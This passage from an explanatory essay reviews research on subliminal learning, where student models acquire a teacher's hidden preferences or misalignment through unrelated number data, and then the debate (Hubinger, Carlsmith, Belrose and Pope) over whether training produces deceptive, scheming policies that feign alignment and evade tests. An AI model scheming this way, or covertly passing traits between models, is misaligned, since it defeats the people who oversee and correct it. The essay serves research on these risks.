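Cloud and colleagues designed a similar experiment with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The network has ten outputs for the digits and a few extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learns to classify digits using only the ten digit outputs. The student starts from the same initial weights as the teacher and learns only to reproduce the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise.

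When Li and colleagues repeated this experiment, the student classified 75.16% of real digits correctly. A student with different starting weights scored 9.52%, about as good as guessing. Both students had the same architecture and task, so the starting weights determined whether they learned anything about digits through imitation.

The trait passed through the layers that all the outputs share, as in the example. Training only the shared layers gave 73.11% accuracy, while training only the extra outputs' own weights left it at 8.37%, the same as without training. Adding more extra outputs helped at first, and the student learned more from noise images than from real digits. The theorem suggests that this is because additional outputs and more varied inputs add different rows to *J*, so more of Δ affects the outputs on the training data, whereas none of it did with the training features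 (0, 1).

Li and colleagues offer the same explanation for their results with Qwen. A student chose the cat in 90.8% of answers when the teacher had responded to number prompts, 63.1% when it had responded to gibberish and 34.3% when it had responded to medical questions. But number prompts are hardly more varied than gibberish, so variety alone does not explain this order.

### Alignment over many steps

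The theorem covers only a step taken at the shared weights. Kitkana and Arora (2026) studied later steps in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, following 100 runs of the MNIST experiment with three extra outputs. The students averaged 55.28% accuracy, with individual runs between 26% and 76%.

During training, the researchers compared the gradient of the imitation loss on noise with the gradient of the classification loss on real digits, which the student did not train on. Both were computed at the student's current weights. If their dot product is positive, a small imitation step also reduces the classification loss. It was positive on about 78% of steps, but the average cosine similarity was only 0.0075, or an angle of about 89.6 degrees.

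The researchers then removed the part of each imitation step that improved classification. Accuracy fell to 10.14%, while the imitation loss followed almost the same curve as before. A student can therefore match the extra outputs without learning to classify digits, and the slight alignment of the gradients determines which solution ordinary training reaches.

This test probably overstates the effect of the alignment somewhat. The researchers changed only the steps that helped classification and left those that harmed it, so the intervention pushed the student away from the trait as well as removing the pull towards it.

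Li and colleagues extended the one-step calculation to many steps. One term in their formula always favours the trait, while others come from changes in the slopes and from the teacher's other training examples. They argue that these other terms average out, but this is an assumption that the formula does not guarantee.

### Pretrained weights and random starting weights

A language model's "starting weights" can mean the random weights before pretraining or the pretrained weights before fine-tuning. The theorem concerns the weights that the teacher and student share when the teacher's trait is added, which are normally the pretrained ones.

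Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, separated the effects of random starting weights and pretraining data by using versions of small language models that differed in one or both. Where the data differed, the Pythia versions saw the same text in a different order, while the OLMo versions saw different collections of text. The table gives the share of students that were more likely than every control to name the teacher's animal, and the median rise in that probability among those students.

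| What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median rise, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: everything | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia: random weights only | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia: data order only | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia: neither | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo: everything | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo: random weights only | 37% | 2.1 |
| OLMo: text collection only | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo: neither | 37% | 2.5 |

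Transfer was much stronger when the teacher and student started fine-tuning from the same pretrained weights. Sharing only the random initial weights helped in Pythia but not in OLMo. Some transfer occurred between models that shared neither, so it does not require common starting weights. The medians in the table exclude students that failed to beat every control, so they overstate typical transfer between different models.

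Tang and colleagues also compared versions of the same Pythia model saved at different stages of pretraining. Transfer through numbers stayed weak for much of pretraining and then rose sharply, even though teachers fine-tuned from the early versions already had a strong preference. The architecture and the random starting weights were the same throughout, so pretraining must have changed the weights in a way that made transfer possible.

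They next tested which feature of the numbers transmits the preference by replacing the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, which removed any pattern in their order. Training on these lists preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. Earlier studies found that shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect in larger models trained as assistants.

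Pairs from the same model had no consistent advantage when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token instead of from its written numbers. But those probabilities include the ones for animal names, and leaving animal names out of the loss sharply reduced transfer in a related test. The probabilities are therefore less clearly unrelated to the trait than a list of numbers is.

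### A steering vector or a random network

The theorem does not directly cover a teacher whose trait comes from a system prompt, because the prompt does not change the teacher's weights. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that such a prompt acts much like a steering vector added to the model's internal activity, and that the student then learns a similar vector.

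The average difference in the teacher's internal activity with and without the trait prompt gave an estimate of its vector. Adding this vector to a model without the prompt made the model generate numbers that transmitted the trait. Removing it from a prompted teacher prevented nearly all the transfer. Fine-tuning produced a vector in a similar direction in the student, and undoing the change along that direction removed more than half of the acquired behaviour.

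This explanation accounts well for which traits transfer. Across 16 animals, preferences tended to transfer better when the teacher's vector shifted Qwen's own preferences more (correlation 0.75). The vector had no effect for four animals, and none of those preferences transferred. The explanation also accounts for the weak transfer between models. A vector for cats changes what a model writes about cats, but it also changes the numbers the model generates in ways specific to that model. For instance, vectors from OLMo made Qwen's numbers harder for OLMo to predict.

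In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) focus on how the trait gets into the numbers. They propose that the teacher acts essentially as a random network, in which accidental connections between weights turn a love of cats into slightly different numbers. The alternative is a meaningful association, such as the teacher writing more nines because cats are said to have nine lives.

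To test the random-network explanation, researchers added random noise to a model's weights and used the same noisy copy as teacher and student. The noise should mask meaningful associations but add accidental connections. The change in preference became 1.9 times as large in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as large in a Llama model, which the steering-vector explanation does not predict. The random-network explanation also accounts for why the teacher and student must share weights, since another model has different accidental connections, and why shuffling does harm in larger models. It fits the Pythia results less well, because number frequencies alone carried much of the preference there.

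The two explanations are partly compatible. Accidental connections could carry the trace of a steering vector into the numbers, and a student with the same connections could recover the vector. A vector that represents cats may also favour related animals, even if the numbers have no meaningful relation to cats. This would fit the results of *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), where preferences for similar traits tended to rise together. Neither explanation readily accounts for the study's finding that a competing trait often gained more than the teacher's own.

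Hadley and Gultepe's results conflict with those of Blank and colleagues on what students learn from prompted teachers. Hadley and Gultepe found that students of teachers with an added steering vector learned a similar vector, but students of prompted teachers did not. The choice of vector may explain part of the disagreement, because Hadley and Gultepe compared the students with a vector taken from requests to talk about an animal, while Blank and colleagues took theirs from the trait prompt itself. But Hadley and Gultepe also trained a steering vector directly on a prompted teacher's numbers, and it did not reliably transmit the preference. They tried this at only one layer in each of two models, so the steering-vector explanation may hold for some models but not others.

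### Which weights the student may change

Most of these students trained low-rank adapters. Nief and colleagues found that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights, so they called the transfer an artefact of the adapter. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, dispute this. When they tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, transfer fell steadily as the rank rose. After training on 25,800 lists of numbers, a rank-1 student named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student that trained all its weights. Feng, Springer and colleagues chose the learning rates that gave the strongest transfer, so ordinary fine-tuning may produce less.

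Transfer does not require a low-rank adapter. A rank-256 adapter trained on 10,000 lists barely acquired the preference, but with an L1 or L2 penalty on its weights, it acquired the preference about as strongly as a rank-8 adapter, or more strongly. Training on more distinct examples also increased transfer, but repeating a small set did not have the same effect. Tang and colleagues observed transfer in Pythia even when they trained all the weights with plain gradient descent.

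Feng and colleagues suggest that the simpler solutions such limits favour express the hidden preference more strongly. A single shift towards cats may slightly improve the predictions for all the lists, whereas a less constrained student can fit the individual lists in other ways. The KL penalty in the last section, which kept misalignment narrow, directly penalised changes on other topics. A penalty on the size of the weights still allows the student's answers about animals to change, if a small change in the weights is enough.

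A student can also fail to acquire a trait that its training data contain. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) kept the model's weights fixed and searched for the system prompt under which it best predicted the teacher's numbers. With unlimited data, this would be the teacher's own prompt, because any prompt that gives different probabilities has a higher expected loss. The method identified the right animal in 18 of 20 attempts with Qwen. It also recovered the trait from numbers that had no effect on students trained in the usual way.

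Hu and colleagues then changed how those students trained. In one version they added meaningless tokens to the student's system prompt, and in another they trained only the embedding matrix, which maps each token to a vector. Both changes strengthened transfer, and models that had shown no sign of it began to acquire the teacher's preference.

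## The dispute over whether training favours deceptive policies

In the last section, a student could match its teacher's outputs with or without picking up the teacher's trait. Researchers who study AI risk worry about a similar ambiguity between honest and deceptive policies. An honest policy does the task because that is its goal, while a deceptive policy does it only because performing well in training will help it pursue some other goal later. If both would earn the same reward, which one training produces depends on inductive bias.

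Estimates of how likely training is to produce deceptive policies differ widely. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022) concludes that training will produce them by default. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) gives a probability of about 25% for a goal-directed model somewhat above human level, trained with standard methods. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) suggests 0.1% or less.

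Carlsmith calls such a deceptive policy a schemer. A schemer must understand that it is being trained, and its goal must extend beyond the episode, the period over which training rewards it. Playing along must also be a good way to gain power later. Carlsmith doubts that it is, partly because training might keep changing the goal even if the policy plays along, in which case the policy would gain little.

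A policy that isn't a schemer can still be misaligned. It may openly pursue a proxy, as the maze agents did, or care only about reward, so evidence against deception is not evidence against goal misgeneralisation.

### The counting argument

Suppose training rewards a model for collecting gold coins. Carlsmith sets out the argument roughly as follows:

1. A policy that isn't deceptive needs a fairly specific goal, such as gold coins, something that nearly always accompanies them, or reward itself.
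2. A deceptive policy can have almost any long-term goal, such as paperclips, staples or happiness, because each of these gives it a reason to collect coins for now.
3. Many more deceptive policies than other policies therefore earn a high reward.
4. Other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a deceptive one.

Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument and gives it little weight, because the last step assumes that training is equally likely to reach each individual policy. He compares the argument to guessing that Bob had dinner at a Chinese restaurant because the area has ten of them for every Mexican one, when Bob may prefer Mexican food.

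A large imbalance in numbers may also be easy to overcome. If there were 2¹⁰⁰ deceptive goals for every honest one, and each step of gradient descent could halve the set of remaining goals, 100 extra steps would offset the imbalance. But a step can rule out deceptive goals only if something in training distinguishes them from honest ones. If the two kinds of policy earn exactly the same reward, training has to distinguish them by something else, such as the size of the weights each needs.

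Carlsmith relies more on what he calls the hazy counting argument, which he admits is unprincipled. The argument is that a model could become deceptive in many ways, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a good reason to think that training avoids them all.

### A deceptive goal may be shorter

Hubinger imagines that a model consists of a world model, a planning procedure and a goal. In a demanding environment, every successful policy needs much the same world model and planning procedure, so the policies differ mainly in how many bits it takes to specify their goals.

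An honest policy's weights may contain a full description of the intended goal, or only a pointer to the part of its world model that represents what the trainers want. Both the description and the pointer must be longer for a more complicated task. A deceptive policy can have whichever long-term goal is shortest to specify, regardless of the task, so Hubinger expects its goal to be shorter than an honest policy's once the task is complicated enough.

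Carlsmith agrees that deceptive goals can probably be simpler but thinks they save very few weights. If a model with a trillion weights uses 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each concept takes about a million weights, or one millionth of the model. A deceptive policy wouldn't save even that much, because it has to understand what the trainers want to give it to them. It can save only on the pointer, the part that picks out which concept is the policy's goal. Picking out one of 2⁵⁰ concepts takes at most 50 bits on average, which at one weight per bit is one twenty-billionth of the model.

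Whether a saving of 50 bits matters depends on why training favours simplicity, and Carlsmith describes two possible reasons. If a simple goal helps only by freeing weights that the model can use to earn more reward, 50 weights in a trillion make almost no difference. But training may also favour simple policies independently of reward. If each extra bit halves a policy's probability, as it nearly did in one of the small networks that Mingard and colleagues studied, a saving of 50 bits makes a policy 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, times as likely.

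Hubinger also expresses the size of the problem in bits. If training favours deception by 10 bits, he thinks a modest change to the training process could reverse the bias, but a bias of 10,000 bits might require a fundamentally different process. He considers the actual number unclear.

Carlsmith also objects that the simplicity argument has an odd implication. If "maximise hydrogen" happened to be the simplest long-term goal, a strong preference for simplicity would give a model that goal even if its training was all about gold coins. One could reply that goals prominent in training become simpler for the model to adopt. But the intended goal and reward are especially prominent in training, so policies that pursue either of them would also become simpler to adopt.

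### The cost of extra reasoning

A deceptive policy needs reasoning that an honest policy does not. It has to work out that collecting coins now serves its real goal, and to check whether it is time to stop pretending, without being fooled by a test. If it tries to undermine its trainers in the meantime, it also has to hide that.

Carlsmith roughly compares the extra reasoning that deception requires with the weights that a simpler goal saves. Suppose a network can perform 10,000 steps of computation in sequence for each input, and deciding to play along takes 10 of them. Deception then uses 0.1% of the available steps, while the million weights saved are only 0.0001% of the model. He concludes that the extra reasoning probably uses a larger share of the network's resources than the simpler goal saves.

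This conclusion assumes that losing a given percentage of the steps does about as much harm as losing the same percentage of the weights, which nobody has established. Deception would also take less computation if the model could store its decision to play along instead of deriving it again for every input. But Carlsmith notes that training might then keep the stored decision and remove the goal that led to it, which would leave a policy with no reason to deceive.

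Hubinger accepts that deceptive policies are slower, but he doubts that this will prevent them, because developers build larger models to allow more computation. He cites an experiment with translation models of different sizes, in which the smallest models that fit the training data did worst on new data. He infers that a strong preference for fast policies would make models generalise badly.

That experiment is hard to interpret because Hubinger treats a small number of weights as a sign of speed, whereas Carlsmith treats it as a sign of simplicity. On Carlsmith's definition, the same result might be evidence against a preference for simplicity. The experiment also varied the size of the whole network, and a large network can still contain a policy that is short or fast.

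Belrose and Pope give two further reasons to think training disfavours deception. They describe modern deep networks as ensembles of shallower ones, which would make long chains of if-then reasoning hard to implement. They also point out that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the input changes, whereas a deceptive policy has to change its behaviour drastically in response to subtle cues.

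Fine-tuned language models can, however, learn to switch to harmful behaviour in response to a cue. GPT-4o learned to do this from poisoned fish recipes, but that training data paired the cue with the harmful behaviour. A deceptive policy would have to learn to switch without ever being rewarded for switching.

### The order in which a model learns

So far the comparison has been between finished policies, but the starting weights and the route through weight space can also affect the outcome of training, as they did for the braking policy. Hubinger therefore considers both the case where similar training runs all reach much the same simple policy and the case where the result depends on what the model learns first.

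He finds some evidence for each. Copies of the language model BERT, fine-tuned on the same data, sometimes generalised very differently, which suggests that the route training takes matters. But networks that grok arithmetic reliably reach the same exact solution. He leans slightly towards thinking the route matters little, though he expects deception in both cases.

Hubinger expects that if the path training takes affects the final model, the model will begin with rough proxies, such as a faulty detector for gold coins. As it learns about the world, it also learns that it is being trained and what its trainers want. It then has more information about the intended goal than its proxies reflect, and training can use this information to raise the reward in several ways.

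Training could perfect the proxies, but each correction brings a smaller improvement than the last. It could replace them with a pointer to what the trainers want, but the pointer may be slightly wrong, as when a duckling follows the first thing it sees instead of its mother. Or it could extend the existing goal from coins in this episode to coins for ever. The model's planning would then lead it to do whatever the trainers want, and Hubinger considers this the shortest route to a high reward. After that, the goal's content doesn't affect the reward, so training does little to correct it.

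Carlsmith finds this argument worrying but not conclusive. Gradient descent makes small changes, and it isn't clear that every small step towards a long-term goal would raise the reward. Early in training, the model has to get its reward without deception, so its goals may already be close to honest ones. Training will also penalise a long-term goal that lowers the reward at that stage, because the model isn't yet pursuing reward as a way to protect that goal.

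### The overfitting parallel

Belrose and Pope object that the counting argument would also prove the false conclusion that training almost always produces networks that memorise their training data instead of generalising. Far more functions memorise than generalise, because a function that merely memorises can give any answers on new data, while one that generalises has to give the right ones.

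They illustrate this with a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 10,000² = 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums. The number of functions that fit all the examples is therefore

19,999^(100,000,000 − 992)

A function drawn at random from these would get about one in 19,999 of the remaining sums right, or roughly 5,000 out of 100 million, whereas real networks generalise on this task.

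A network's architecture allows functions that fit the training data but fail on new data. Belrose and Pope cite experiments in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues rewarded networks for failing on held-out data. These networks fitted the training data almost perfectly but scored below 53% on a test where guessing gives 50%. A normally trained network scored 98.5%, and many of the failing networks lay close to it in weight space.

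This parallel refutes the inference that training is more likely to produce a kind of policy because more functions implement it, but it doesn't show that training avoids deceptive policies. A deceptive policy would keep up its pretence on new data that resemble the training data, so success on such data is no evidence against deception.

The hazy counting argument is harder to refute by comparison with overfitting, because it supports giving weight to deception only in the absence of other evidence. Researchers now have plenty of evidence about overfitting and much less about deception. Still, the same kind of reasoning would have misled them about overfitting before they had that evidence, which is a reason to trust it less about deception.

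Belrose and Pope also reject the idea that a model contains a separate goal that training can swap for another. They think a trained model has many habits that depend on context, and that "goal" is a label people use to summarise its behaviour. The maze agent that headed for the top-right corner and turned towards nearby cheese fits this description well. If most models are like this, counting possible goals reveals little about them. But a policy without a separate goal component can still behave differently after training than during it.

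Another problem is that assigning equal probabilities gives different results depending on what one counts. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), a post on a discussion forum, illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it. The probability is 1/3 if the chord's two endpoints are chosen uniformly at random, 1/2 if its distance from the centre is, and 1/4 if its midpoint is chosen uniformly from all points in the circle.

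One reader replied that friendly goals would be rare under almost any reasonable way of counting. The post's author answered that this is itself a counting argument, applied to ways of counting. The author still thinks counts provide some evidence, but less the further they are from how training works.

### Counting weight settings instead of functions

In the discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay, defenders of the counting argument said that the count should cover weight settings. Simple functions correspond to more weight settings, so this count is compatible with networks that generalise. According to a comment on a related essay, *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), Hubinger and others never meant to count functions. Critics had some reason to read the argument differently, since Hubinger introduces it in a talk by asking how many models there are of each kind, and says that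 deceptive ones are the most numerous because they can have any goal. But Hubinger also describes simplicity in the talk as the number of bits needed to single out a policy.

Counting functions and counting the weight settings that produce them can give opposite results. Suppose 100 deceptive functions and one honest function all earn the maximum reward, and random weights produce each deceptive function with probability 2⁻³⁰ and the honest one with probability 2⁻²⁰. Deceptive functions are then 100 times as numerous, but random weights are about ten times as likely to produce the honest function as to produce any of the 100 deceptive ones.

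| | Deceptive | Honest | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of functions | 100 | 1 | 100 to 1 for deception |
| Share of weight settings | 100 × 2⁻³⁰ ≈ 9.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 2⁻²⁰ ≈ 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ | About 10 to 1 for honesty |

The number of deceptive functions still matters. With 1,024 of them, deception and honesty would be equally likely, and with 10,000, deception would be about ten times as likely.

Counting weight settings doesn't necessarily favour honesty, either. In a comment on Belrose and Pope's essay, Steven Byrnes argued that the counting and simplicity arguments are equivalent, because a shorter specification leaves more bits free to take any value. For example, suppose 12 bits of a model's weights encode its goal. An honest policy requires particular values for all 12, but a deceptive policy requires them only for the two bits that make the goal long-term. The other 10 can take any value,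 so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 deceptive settings for every honest one.

Now suppose that deception also needs particular values for 15 other bits, which the model uses to reason about its training and which can take any value in an honest policy. Only one in 2¹⁵ = 32,768 settings of those bits would allow deception, so honesty would be favoured by 32 to 1.

Byrnes's answer to this kind of extra requirement is that a powerful AI would need the ability to plan and deceive anyway. If its ordinary tasks already fix those 15 bits, honest policies must fix them too, and the ratio returns to 1,024 to 1 in favour of deception. The disagreement is therefore partly about how many bits deception must fix beyond those the task requires.

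For the same reason, Byrnes gives little weight to evidence from simple agents. The other reader had pointed out that adding a few training levels with the coin elsewhere largely corrected the CoinRun agent's goal misgeneralisation, which suggests that training doesn't choose among goals at random. Byrnes replied that such agents are far too simple to scheme. An agent that can scheme can give the right answers whatever its goal, so every goal is compatible with the training data. More varied training levels may therefore fail to remove a deceptive policy, even though they can remove a simple proxy.

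### What researchers would have to measure

To fill in the table for a real model, researchers would need to know which policies are deceptive. Behavioural tests may not reveal this, because a deceptive policy behaves honestly whenever it recognises a test. Hubinger expects that staged opportunities to misbehave would expose some early deceptive models but would stop working as models become more capable. Researchers would therefore need either a reliable way to read a model's goals from its internal activity, or models they had deliberately made deceptive.

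They would also need to know the total share of weight settings that produce each kind of policy. That total includes regions far from any network they had trained, which EleutherAI's estimator doesn't cover. For a fine-tuned language model, the relevant distribution over weight settings would be centred on the pretrained weights instead of random ones.

Even if the exact shares were known, they would predict the outcome only if gradient descent reached policies roughly in proportion to them. To check this, researchers could train a small model many times and count how often it became deceptive. If none of 300 independent runs produced a deceptive model, they could be 95% confident that the rate was below about 1%. Showing that it was below 0.1% would take about 3,000 such runs and a perfect test for deception.

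An experiment needing fewer resources could follow the method Soligo and colleagues used in 2026 to compare narrow and general misalignment. Researchers would train an honest and a deliberately deceptive version of the same model until both earned the same reward, then compare how much each version's weights had to change. They could also continue training the deceptive version on the original task to see whether it became honest.

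One deceptive model would be little evidence of the total share of weight settings that produce deceptive policies, which in the example is spread over 100 functions. The deceptive policy that researchers construct may also need a larger change to the weights than one that training would find. The experiment could therefore show that a small change is enough to produce deception, but not that every deceptive policy needs a large one.
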